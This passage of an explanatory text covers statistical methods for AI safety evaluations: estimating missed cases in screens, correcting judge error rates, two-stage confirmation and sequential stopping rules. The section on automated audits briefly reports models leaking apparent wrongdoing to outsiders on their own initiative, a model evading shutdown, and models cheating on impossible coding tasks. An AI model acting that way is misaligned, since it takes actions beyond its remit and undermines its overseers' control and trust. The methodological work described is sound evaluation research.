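When misses are rare, every possible result of an audit can give an estimate far from the true figure, which the standard errors in the table do not show. Suppose that experts have read all 5,085 flagged transcripts, found 90 harmful ones, and now check 1,000 of the 94,915 discarded transcripts at random. Ten of the discarded transcripts are harmful, making the true total 100, but the experts have about a 90% chance of finding none of the ten. They would then estimate 90 cases and a sensitivity of 100%, just as if they had not checked. If they find one, it counts as about 95 harmful transcripts, and the estimate jumps to 185 cases and a sensitivity of 49%. Finding more than one would raise the estimated number of cases further.

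A confidence bound is more informative. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 1,000 transcripts gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.3% on the miss share, or about 285 of the discarded transcripts. The evaluators could then claim that the collection contains between 90 and 375 harmful transcripts and that the screen's sensitivity is at least 24%. This is much better than an upper limit of 95% for the failure rate, but still imprecise for 167 hours of reading.

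Claiming a sensitivity of at least 80% would require ruling out more than about 22 misses. To do that, reviewers would have to label around 12,700 discarded transcripts without finding a harmful one. This would take some 2,100 hours, compared with 850 for reading all the flagged transcripts. A screen with ten misses would probably fail this test, because a sample of that size would contain at least one of them about three times out of four.

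The evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by using the screen's scores to choose which transcripts to check. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, about eight of the ten missed transcripts are among the 15,000 that scored just below the threshold. Checking 1,000 of those gives a 42% chance of finding a miss, and each miss found counts as only 15 in the estimate. The other 80,000 transcripts still need some checks, because a model that misbehaves in an unfamiliar way may produce harmful transcripts with very low scores. Splitting the 1,000 labels about evenly between the two groups lowers the standard error from 31 cases to 23.

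### An audit of 6,729 exclusions

Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, audited the records a language model discarded in a study of software faults. They searched 7,509 public records for reports of one type of bug in the programs that run AI models. Each record received two separate model reviews, and a third settled disagreements. This screen kept 780 records and discarded the other 6,729. People eventually confirmed 264 of the 780 as the right type of bug.

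Li and colleagues drew 600 of the 6,729 discarded records at random and gave them to two human reviewers, without telling them that the screen had rejected the records. The reviewers found four that the screen should have kept. At that rate, the screen missed about 45 records in total (6,729 × 4/600), with a 95% interval from 14 to 111. It correctly kept 264, so its estimated sensitivity is 264/(264 + 45), or 85%, with an interval from 70% to 95%.

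The audit is a good model for safety evaluations because Li and colleagues fixed their definitions before drawing the sample and reported the interval as well as the estimate. It also shows how imprecise such estimates are. They drew the 600 records in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one missed records. If they had audited only one batch, they would have estimated the sensitivity at 100%, 72% or 89%, depending on which one.

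The reviewers' disagreements also matter at this scale. Before discussion, they disagreed on eight of the 600 records, twice the number they finally agreed were misses. Settling two of those eight disagreements differently would have changed the estimate by about 22 missed records.

The audit's formal pass criterion was a much weaker test than the sensitivity estimate. Li and colleagues required evidence that at least 95% of the discarded records were correct exclusions, so the audit could have passed with up to 21 misses in the sample. That many would scale up to about 236, for a sensitivity of only 53%. The 95% criterion is a target for negative predictive value, which is high whenever cases are rare, so evaluators would do better to set a target for sensitivity.

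### When a correction doubles the estimate

Correcting for discarded items can change a result substantially. *Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia* (Chaimowicz and Burdorf, 2015) reviewed Brazilian surveys in which interviewers gave older people a short memory test and doctors examined those who did poorly. In the three most reliable of these surveys, the crude prevalence among people aged 65 and over was between 7.1% and 8.3%. Weighting raised it to between 15.2% and 16.3%.

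Missed cases account for only part of the increase. In two of the surveys, more than a third of the people who did poorly on the memory test never had the second examination. The weighted estimate includes the cases expected among them, which the crude estimate probably leaves out.

The estimates of missed cases are also uncertain. In a survey in Ribeirão Preto, doctors found dementia in 3.3% of the people they examined who had passed the memory test. The published error rates are consistent with a single case among about 30 people, which would give a 95% interval of 0.1% to 17%. In the third survey, doctors examined nobody who had passed. Chaimowicz and Burdorf assumed that 10% of those people had dementia, and these assumed cases make up more than half of the survey's adjusted prevalence. If the rate were 4%, close to what the other two surveys found, the adjusted prevalence would be about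 11% instead of 16%.

The review's own figures still seem to be affected by verification bias. For the two surveys that checked people who had passed the memory tests, it lists sensitivities of 94% and 99%. These match the results of counting only the people whom doctors examined. Weighting those who passed and those who failed by their real numbers gives about 76% and 79%.

### Working back from the share flagged

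Instead of sampling discarded items, evaluators can correct the share of items flagged, using error rates measured on a separate labeled set. The share flagged is made up of true and false alarms:

share flagged = rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper:

rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

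In the running example, this gives (5.085% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or exactly 0.1%. The method needs no new labels from the collection. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for correcting scores from language-model judges.

It works poorly for rare failures, because the numerator is then a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. If the evaluators had measured the false positive rate as 4.9% instead of 5%, they would have estimated 217 cases instead of 100. If they had measured it as 5.1%, they would have estimated −18. Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

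variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here r is the rate, p the share flagged, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Evaluators compute p from the n screened items, and estimate f from m₀ labeled non-cases and s from m₁ labeled cases. With 1,000 labeled non-cases, the standard error in the running example is about 810 cases. Even if the evaluators knew s and f exactly, the standard error would still be 82, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from one collection to the next.

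The estimator is not useful when the screen flags nothing. The formula then gives a negative rate, or zero if the false positive rate is zero. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence interval at zero, since a negative rate is impossible. A zero estimate is the same whether the screen catches 90% of cases or 10%. If the screen flagged nothing in the labeled set either, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

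The corrected rule of three accounts for the screen's sensitivity by setting the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/(n × sensitivity). If a screen flags none of 100,000 transcripts, the bound is about three harmful transcripts at 90% sensitivity and 30 at 10%. Evaluators need a sensitivity measured on cases similar to the failures they are worried about.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also starts from the share flagged, but corrects it with a random sample of labeled items from the collection itself. The rate equals the share flagged minus the amount by which that share overstates the rate. Evaluators can measure the overstatement directly in the labeled sample:

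rate = share flagged among unlabeled items − (share flagged in the labeled sample − share of cases in the labeled sample)

This is correct on average however bad the screen is, and it doesn't require the evaluators to know the sensitivity or the false positive rate. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the screen:

rate = share of cases in the labeled sample + λ × (share flagged among unlabeled items − share flagged in the labeled sample)

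Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the screen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the basic method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It also proves that for yes-or-no labels, no method using a random labeled sample is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

Their formulas allow a comparison for the running example's screen, with 2,000 labels and 100,000 transcripts. The right-hand column shows a collection where failures are common:

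| Method | Standard error with 100 cases | Standard error with 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, no screen | 71 | 1,025 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 580 | 668 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 493 | 589 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 70 | 560 |
| Two-phase sampling with the best split | 37 | 547 |

When failures are common, all the methods that use the screen clearly improve on labels alone. When they are rare, Rogan-Gladen and basic prediction-powered inference are much worse than ignoring the screen. The 2,000 labeled transcripts contain about 100 false alarms, a number that typically varies by about ten, and scaling up to the whole collection multiplies that variation by 50. PPI++ avoids the problem by setting λ to about 0.02, which gives the screen almost no weight. Two-phase sampling does best because it puts more of the labels on flagged items, where most of the failures are. Chen and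 colleagues' proofs don't cover that design because they assume the labeled items are a random sample of the whole collection.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its larger variance, because evaluators often reuse old labels. If the labeled transcripts came from an earlier collection in which 10% were harmful, the screen would have flagged 13.5% of that collection, overstating the rate by 3.5 percentage points. Subtracting 3.5 points from the 5.085% flagged in the new collection gives about 1.6%, or nearly 1,600 harmful transcripts when the true number is 100. Rogan-Gladen would still be correct on average if the screen's sensitivity and false positive rate had not changed.

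### Comparing two models

That proviso often fails when evaluators compare models. Suppose model A has 100 harmful transcripts in 100,000, and the screen catches 90% of them. Model B has 150 in 100,000, but its kind of misbehavior is harder for the screen to catch, so the screen finds only 60% of them. Both models end up with 90 confirmed cases and look equally safe, although B misbehaves 50% more often.

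Rogan-Gladen does not fix this if the evaluators use A's error rates for both models. It estimates 100 cases for A and 97 for B, so B now looks slightly safer. In general, if the false positive rates are equal, the estimate for B is:

estimated rate for B = true rate for B × (B's sensitivity − false positive rate) / (A's sensitivity − false positive rate)

Differences in the false positive rate distort the estimate more. If B's harmless transcripts triggered the screen 6% of the time instead of 5%, the estimate for B would rise by nearly 1,200 cases that do not exist.

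Fiedler (2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*) tested how much a judge's accuracy can vary with the model whose answers it judges. Two language models answered multiple-choice questions, and two larger ones judged whether the answers were right. Fiedler measured each judge's accuracy with Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, so a perfect judge has a J of 1 and one that does no better than chance has a J of 0. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. The other judge showed a similar gap. On mathematics questions the differences were smaller, and chance could explain them.

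Because Rogan-Gladen divides by J, a low J magnifies any difference between the models' error rates. In the harder of the two subjects, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. These experiments show that it is risky to assume a screen works equally well on every model. They involved grading right and wrong answers, which are both common, so they don't show how large the gaps would be for rare harmful behaviour.

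Fiedler advises evaluators to measure J separately for each model, but this takes much of the labeling effort that a shared correction was meant to save. Rare failures make the measurement harder, because estimating sensitivity requires harmful transcripts that the screen did not select. In the example above, the screen discarded 60 of B's harmful transcripts and ten of A's. If experts checked 1,000 discarded transcripts from each model, they would have a 47% chance of finding at least one of B's harmful transcripts. Checking about 4,700 from each would raise that chance to 95%, but they would also have a 40% chance of finding at least one of A's, so finding one harmful transcript would not be enough to tell the models apart.

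## Screening many candidate problems before confirming a few

Evaluators also use screens to decide which possible problems deserve a closer look. Each item is then a hypothesis, for example that one prompt makes a model fail unusually often, or that a new version is less safe than the old one. A case is a true hypothesis. The screen tests every hypothesis briefly, and a confirmation stage tests the most worrying ones at length.

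### What the screen gains and loses

Suppose evaluators have 500 candidate problems. For each they calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the candidate is harmless. If all 500 are harmless and the evaluators count every p-value below 0.05 as a problem, they will report about 25 problems. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/500, or 0.0001. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, but detecting a real problem also takes much stronger evidence. If a screen first cuts the 500 candidates to 25, the confirmation threshold rises to 0.05/25, or 0.002.

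The screen also misses some real problems. Power, like sensitivity, multiplies across independent stages, so a screen with 80% power and a confirmation stage with 90% power have 72% power overall.

To see whether the trade is worth making, suppose that the screen runs the model 100 times on each candidate and passes on those with p-values below 0.05. If the test statistics follow bell curves, a problem large enough to give the screen 80% power needs about 280 runs for 90% power at the 0.002 threshold. Three designs then compare as follows:

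| Design | Threshold | Total runs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 runs on every candidate | 0.0001 | 57,000 | 14% |
| 280 runs on every candidate | 0.0001 | 140,000 | 67% |
| 100 runs on every candidate, then 280 on the 25 that pass | 0.002 | 57,000 | 72% |

The screen helps mainly because it directs the extra runs to the candidates most likely to be real problems. The relaxed threshold that comes from testing fewer candidates is not enough by itself. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, looked for genes that behave differently in two groups of patients. When they discarded half the genes at random before testing, they made about half as many discoveries.

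### Why the worst candidates look worse than they are

Suppose each of 500 prompts makes a model fail 10% of the time, and evaluators run each prompt ten times. A prompt has a 1.3% chance of four or more failures, so about six will reach that count by luck. Those six will have an average apparent failure rate of 41%. If the evaluators run them again, the model will fail on them 10% of the time on average.

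The drop is smaller when some prompts really are worse. If 20 of the 500 fail half the time and the rest fail 10% of the time, about 23 prompts will show four or more failures, and about 17 of those will be from the 20. The 23 average a 51% failure rate in the original runs and 39% in new ones.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. Qwen 2.5 7B failed at least once on 771 prompts in the short run, and it failed again on 764 of these in the long one. This is weak evidence that their failure rates held up, because one failure in 150 tries was enough to count, and a prompt that fails only 2% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many tries. The failure rate across all prompts barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but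 selection had not inflated this rate in the first place because it included every prompt.

The short run also missed many prompts. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in five runs, 790 failed at least once in the long run, so the short run found only 49% of the prompts that failed in the long one. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, it found 26%. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing all five runs.

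However, some of the 790 may be grading errors. The automated judge disagreed with a human on 40 of 200 responses. Even if it wrongly flagged only one safe response in 1,000, a prompt that never fails would have a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 runs. That is close to the 16% of clean prompts that later appeared to fail.

Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the five-run results to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later. The tenth it ranked riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked nearly as well. Evaluators could use such a ranking to spend part of the confirmation budget on candidates the screen would otherwise discard.

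### When the second test stays valid

Confirmation on fresh data is valid no matter how the evaluators chose the candidates. Selection affects which candidates reach the second stage, but not the results of new runs, so a harmless candidate still has only a 0.2% chance of being confirmed at the 0.002 threshold.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to compare two versions of a model. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. A second model then scores responses from held-out data without being shown which version produced them, and a statistical test checks whether the scores differ. A correction across all the hypotheses limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, to 5%.

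If new runs are too expensive, evaluators can screen and test on the same data. Bourgon and colleagues showed that this requires a filter statistic that is independent of the test statistic when the candidate problem is not real. To be useful, the filter statistic must also be related to the test statistic when the problem is real. Using gene activity data from 79 leukaemia patients in two groups, they first dropped the genes whose activity varied least across all the patients, ignoring the groups, and then tested the remaining genes for a difference between groups. This increased discoveries by up to 50%. Filtering on average activity worked less well, and dropping more than a quarter of the genes that way substantially reduced discoveries.

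The same idea works for comparing two models. Suppose evaluators run each prompt ten times on each model and keep only prompts with at least four failures in the 20 runs. If the models are equally safe on a prompt that has exactly four failures, the chance that all four came from the same model is 8.7%. The filter doesn't change that chance because it depends only on the total number of failures. Fisher's exact test, which treats that total as fixed, therefore remains valid.

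Suppose evaluators comparing two models keep only the prompts on which at least one model failed four or more times. They keep a prompt with four failures in total only if all four came from one model, so every such prompt they keep appears to show a difference between the models. Bourgon and colleagues found the same fault in a filter that keeps genes with a high average in at least one group. Ordinary p-values calculated after such a filter are too small.

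Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010) showed in *Filtering, FDR and power* that a filter also biases the correction for multiple tests unless the filter removes harmless candidates evenly across the whole range of p-values.

### Combining the data from both stages

Geneticists faced this problem when they began searching hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for links to disease. To save money, they measured every marker in some of their subjects and only the promising markers in the rest. The standard analysis treated the second stage as a replication and ignored the first-stage data once a marker had passed. Skol and colleagues (2006) showed in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* that analysing both stages together gives more statistical power. As *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains, the joint analysis uses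 the strength of the first-stage result as well as the fact that it passed the threshold.

In return, the joint test needs a stricter threshold. Because the first-stage data helped select the candidates, the correction has to count every hypothesis that entered the screen. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* applied this approach to 3,205 genes, with equal samples in the two stages and a first-stage threshold of 0.01. About 32 genes would pass that threshold by chance. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, a replication test of 32 genes would use a threshold of about 0.0016, while the joint test would use about 0.000016.

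For the 500 candidate problems, the thresholds are 0.002 for replication and 0.0001 for joint analysis. If the confirmation stage uses 100 runs per candidate, as many as the screen, replication has 28% power and joint analysis has 41%. With 280 runs, the difference is much smaller, 72% for replication and about 73% for joint analysis, because the screen's 100 runs add little to a larger second stage. Joint analysis is therefore most useful when the screen has used a large share of the total runs.

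If evaluators combined the two equal stages but kept the 0.002 threshold, the chance of at least one false confirmation among 500 harmless candidates would be about 55% instead of 5%.

Joint analysis also leaves the estimated failure rate inflated by selection. For the six lucky prompts, pooling the ten original runs with ten new ones gives an average failure rate of about 26%, although the true rate is 10%. Evaluators can use both stages to decide whether a problem exists, but they should estimate how often it occurs from the new runs alone.

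### Automated audits that search scenarios

In an automated audit, language models search for candidate problems and produce the evidence for them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a widely used tool for this. A person describes a scenario, and an auditor model acts it out with the target model, playing the users and simulating the software tools. A judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

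The first published audit covered 111 scenarios and 14 target models. Five auditor models each ran every scenario once per target, which produced 555 transcripts per target, and five judges scored each transcript. Scoring a transcript several times helps to check the judges, but only a new run can show whether the target would behave that way again. Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a target misbehaves in any one scenario. A target that misbehaves 10% of the time has a 33% chance of producing exactly one bad transcript in five, and a target that misbehaves 40% of the time has a 26% chance.

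Anthropic ran new experiments to follow up one finding, that some models had reported apparent wrongdoing at a fictional company to outsiders on their own initiative. The researchers identified four possible influences from transcripts of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and tested them in controlled experiments on several models. One influence, story-like hints of a cover-up, had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. The post presents other striking transcripts, including one of a model evading shutdown, as examples and reports no repeat runs of them. Anthropic later released a companion tool, Bloom, which could serve as a second stage. According to Anthropic, it takes a single behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour occurs.

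Screening can begin before the audit. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which has 181 scenarios, recommends trying draft scenarios on a few models first, sometimes including older models, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find scenarios that can provoke bad behaviour, but it could discard scenarios that only newer models would fail.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a confirmation stage into the audit. They first tested existing methods in which language models look for patterns in another model's behaviour, and found false discovery rates between 40% and 95%. They then used half of the query budget for the search and the other half to test each reported pattern on new queries.

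To decide which patterns to report, they used a procedure called eBH. It converts each test result into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the pattern is not real, so a large value is evidence that it is. The procedure finds the largest k that satisfies:

k × (k-th largest e-value) / maximum number of candidates ≥ 1 / target false discovery rate

The procedure then reports the k patterns with the largest e-values. With up to 25 candidates and a target of 10%, a single pattern needs an e-value of 250 to qualify alone, but ten patterns can qualify together if each has an e-value of at least 25. The guarantee holds even when the candidates overlap, as "flatters doctors" and "flatters experts" do.

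This second stage lowered the false discovery rate to about 10%, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Part of the loss comes from having to set the maximum number of candidates in advance, because setting it too high makes the test needlessly strict. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number of candidates it actually tested, which requires restricting how earlier results can influence which candidate it tests next. It made more true discoveries with the same guarantee.

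None of these methods can confirm a pattern that the search never proposed. Madras and colleagues count true discoveries instead of calculating power, because nobody can list all the real patterns in a model's behaviour. The 36% loss is therefore relative to what the search found without the correction, and the share of all real patterns that the search missed is unknown.

New runs help rule out failures that occurred by chance, but they don't correct for a judge that makes the same mistake each time. Confirmation therefore also needs human reviewers or a different kind of check. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), people confirmed only 19 of 312 candidate failures that automated checks had identified.

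A rerun also confirms a result only for the set-up that produced it. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material and scored, from 1 to 10, how often the target cheated on impossible coding tasks. For one auditor-target pair, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read the target's transcripts from a related test. For another pair, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor could consult a real codebase.

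Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the abstract of the paper describing the related test. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on two other behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Each average came from about 20 runs, but more runs of the same set-up would not have shown how much the score depended on the auditor's material. To claim that a behaviour is common, evaluators would have to vary the auditor's instructions and materials in the confirmation stage as well.

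## Stopping early with sequential and two-stage tests

The tests in the previous section used a preset number of runs. The confirmation stage ran the model 280 times on each surviving candidate, even if the first 50 runs had made the answer clear. A sequential test saves runs by letting evaluators check results as they arrive and stop early. They need to set the stopping rule beforehand, because checking repeatedly changes both the false alarm rate and the chance of missing a real problem.

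### What goes wrong with repeated looks

Suppose evaluators compare the failure rates of two equally safe models at the 5% significance level. If they test once, after the last run, they have a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. If they test after each fifth of the runs and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to 14%. With ten equally spaced tests it is 19%, with 20 it is 25%, and with no limit on the number of tests a false alarm is eventually certain. The chance rises because each test is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result, and evaluators who stop at the first one never collect the later data that would probably have made it non-significant again.

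Evaluators can make the opposite mistake by stopping as soon as a model looks safe. The first batch of runs then screens the model, and a model that gets through without a failure receives no further tests. If that model is dangerous, the early stop is a first-stage miss.

### Simon's two-stage design

Phase II cancer trials have a standard design that limits both kinds of error. In these trials, doctors give a new drug to a small group of patients to see whether enough tumours shrink to justify a larger trial. Simon (1989), in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials*, searched for designs that stop after a first group if too few tumours have shrunk, and that treat as few patients as possible when the drug doesn't work. Simon notes that the designs also suit trials that count toxic reactions, which are closer to the failures that AI evaluators count.

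The first design in Simon's tables separates a rate of 5% from a rate of 25%, with at most a 10% chance of error in either direction. Adapted to a model's failures, it has two steps:

1. Run the model nine times. If there are no failures, stop and conclude that the failure rate is low.
2. Otherwise, continue to 24 runs. Conclude that the rate is high if at least three of the 24 failed, and low if not.

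If the true failure rate is p, the chance of an early stop is (1 − p)⁹. That is 63% at a rate of 5% and 7.5% at a rate of 25%. The average number of runs is 9 + 15 × (1 − chance of an early stop), which gives:

| True failure rate | Chance of stopping after 9 runs | Chance of concluding that the rate is high | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.1% | 10.3 |
| 5% | 63% | 9.3% | 14.5 |
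| 10% | 39% | 36% | 18.2 |
| 25% | 7.5% | 90.3% | 22.9 |

At a true rate of 25%, the design wrongly classifies the rate as low 9.7% of the time, and early stopping accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. Running the model 24 times in every case, with the same cut-off of three failures, would reduce this error to 4.0%. *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis* counts a first-stage stop at the higher rate as a type 2 error (a miss). As in any cascade, the sensitivities of the two stages multiply (92.5% × 97.6% = 90.3%).

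Kim and Schell (2019), in *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs*, describe the risk of a false early stop as a weakness of Simon's optimal design. Simon's tables include an alternative, the minimax design, which keeps the maximum number of runs as small as possible. For the same two rates, it stops after 13 runs if all are clean and otherwise continues to 20. It also misses a 25% rate 9.7% of the time overall, but the early stop accounts for only 2.4 points of that. When the true rate is 5%, it takes about two more runs on average than the optimal design.

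Stopping early for danger has no such drawback, because three failures in the first nine runs already settle the verdict. If the model's failure rate is 25%, this would happen in 40% of tests. Simon left this option out because doctors with a promising drug usually want to treat more patients and learn how well it works. Safety evaluators might also want the extra runs, to learn how often and in what ways the model fails.

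A rule that stops only on clean results makes the measured failure rate too low. At a true rate of 5%, the measured rate under this design averages 3.0%, because 63% of evaluations end with an estimate of zero. Evaluators should calculate the rates and intervals they report with a method that accounts for the stopping rule.

The first nine runs also have to be typical of the rest. Simon warns against a very small first stage when patients vary a lot, since the first few may not represent the group. An evaluator who works through prompts topic by topic has the same problem, because the first nine could all come from a topic on which the model is safe. Drawing the prompts in random order avoids this.

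### Short clean streaks and rare failures

Nine runs are enough to catch most models with a 25% failure rate, but serious failures are usually much rarer. If evaluators call a model safe after 50 clean runs, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 60% chance of passing. By the rule of three, evaluators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate.

The length of the first stage therefore has to depend on the lowest failure rate that the evaluators want to catch. Simon describes an older design by Gehan that stops a trial if none of the first 14 patients responds. The design uses 14 patients because a treatment with a target response rate of 20% would produce no responses among them less than 5% of the time. If evaluators used 14 runs for a model that fails 1% of the time, they would see no failures and stop early in 87% of evaluations.

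In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's answers to a single prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is). They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. When a sample contains no harmful answers, their upper limit on the probability of harm works like the rule of three, but at 99% confidence. After 50 answers with none harmful, the limit is still 10%.

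Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to turn up. They steer the model towards harmful text, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the harmful answers they find. However the search was done, the sum is a lower limit on the true probability of harm, because any harmful answers it missed could only increase the total. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities and a classifier that labels harmful text correctly. It can't show that a model is safe, since a search that finds nothing gives a lower limit of zero.

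### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Simon limited the designs to two stages because doctors may have to wait weeks to see whether a tumour shrinks, and they would have to stop recruiting patients in the meantime. A language model often finishes a run in minutes, so evaluators can check the results after every run. The classic method for doing this is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in factories.

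The test compares two specific failure rates, a lower one p₀ and a higher one p₁. After each run, evaluators calculate how much more probable the results so far would be at p₁ than at p₀. After n runs with k failures, this likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a running score. Each failure adds ln(p₁/p₀), and each pass adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. The evaluators accept the higher rate if the score reaches an upper bound, accept the lower rate if it reaches a lower bound, and otherwise continue.

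The bounds follow from the error rates the evaluators are willing to accept. Let α be the chance of accepting p₁ when p₀ is true (a false alarm), and β the chance of accepting p₀ when p₁ is true (a miss). Suppose the test stops for danger when the likelihood ratio reaches A. Every sequence of results that ends there is at least A times as probable at p₁ as at p₀. The same must hold for all those sequences together, so 1 − β is at least A × α, and A is at most (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning for the lower bound gives β/(1 − α). Wald used these two limits as the bounds:

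upper bound = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower bound = ln(β/(1 − α))

When evaluators test a failure rate of 1% against 5% with both error rates set at 5%, each failure adds ln(5), or 1.609, to the log-likelihood ratio, and each pass subtracts 0.041. The test stops when the total reaches either bound, plus or minus ln(19), or 2.944. A model with no failures reaches the lower bound after 72 runs, and the evaluators accept the 1% rate. Each failure requires 39 more passes, so a model with one failure needs 112 runs in total. The evaluators accept the 5% rate if two failures occur within the first eight runs or three within the first 48.

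An exact calculation for this test gives:

| True failure rate | Chance of accepting the 1% rate | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.1% | 113 |
| 2.5% | 54% | 158 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 79 |

The false alarm rate is 2.9%, lower than the planned 5%, because a failure moves the score so far that it usually overshoots the upper bound. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 181 to keep both error rates within 5%. Wald's test takes 38% fewer runs on average if the true failure rate is 1%, and 57% fewer if it is 5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates takes fewer runs on average at either of these failure rates.

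Some tests take many more runs than the average, because Wald's rule sets no maximum. Evaluators with a limited budget can add one, but they then need a rule for what to conclude when a test reaches it without a verdict, and that rule introduces further errors.

Accepting the 1% rate means that the results fit 1% much better than 5%, but it doesn't establish that the failure rate is 1% or less. By the rule of three, 72 clean runs only exclude rates above about 4%, and the table shows that a model with a rate of 2.5% gets the favourable verdict slightly more than half the time. Evaluators concerned about rarer failures have to choose lower rates for the test, which makes it longer. Testing 0.1% against 0.5% with the same error rates takes 734 clean runs.

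### Spending the error allowance across planned looks

Looking after every run is inconvenient when people have to grade the results in batches. A group-sequential test allows a few looks, and divides the total allowance for false alarms among them. With a 5% allowance and five looks, the Bonferroni correction would test at the 1% level each time. That is stricter than necessary, because the looks share data and their false alarms overlap. Two standard designs take account of the overlap:

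| Look | p-value needed to stop, equal thresholds (Pocock) | p-value needed to stop, strict early thresholds (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Equal thresholds and strict early thresholds both have an overall false alarm rate of 5%. To keep 90% power, the maximum number of runs must be 21% larger than in a single-look test if the thresholds are equal, and 3% larger if the early ones are strict. Equal thresholds stop the test sooner when a problem is large. Strict early thresholds stop it early only when the result is extreme, but they leave the final look almost as sensitive as it would be without the earlier looks. Simon describes Fleming's multi-stage design for cancer trials as similarly conservative about stopping early, and considers it a poor choice when most of the drugs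 under test are likely to be inactive, because those trials should end quickly.

These thresholds assume equally spaced looks, but an error-spending function removes that restriction. It sets in advance how much of the allowance the evaluators may have used after any given share of the planned runs. For example, a function that releases the allowance evenly permits a total of 1% after a fifth of the runs and 2.5% after half. Evaluators can then add or move a look and calculate its threshold from the allowance that has become available since the last one. The guarantee holds as long as they don't use the results so far to decide when to look.

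A test that can stop early for apparent safety needs a second spending function, which sets how much of the allowed chance of a miss is used at each look. Simon's optimal design has a 9.7% chance of a miss, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the first look, after nine of 24 runs. That makes sense when the main aim is to spare patients an ineffective drug. In a safety evaluation, a miss can mean releasing a dangerous model, so evaluators would do better to use very little of the allowance at early looks.

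### Confidence sequences

Evaluators don't always know in advance how many times they will check the results, or what decision they will make. They may want to watch an estimate of the failure rate and stop when it is precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow this, because its guarantee applies at one sample size chosen beforehand (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*). The guarantee can fail if the results determine when to stop.

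A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. Evaluators can therefore check the results after every run, stop for any reason, or continue past their planned stopping point.

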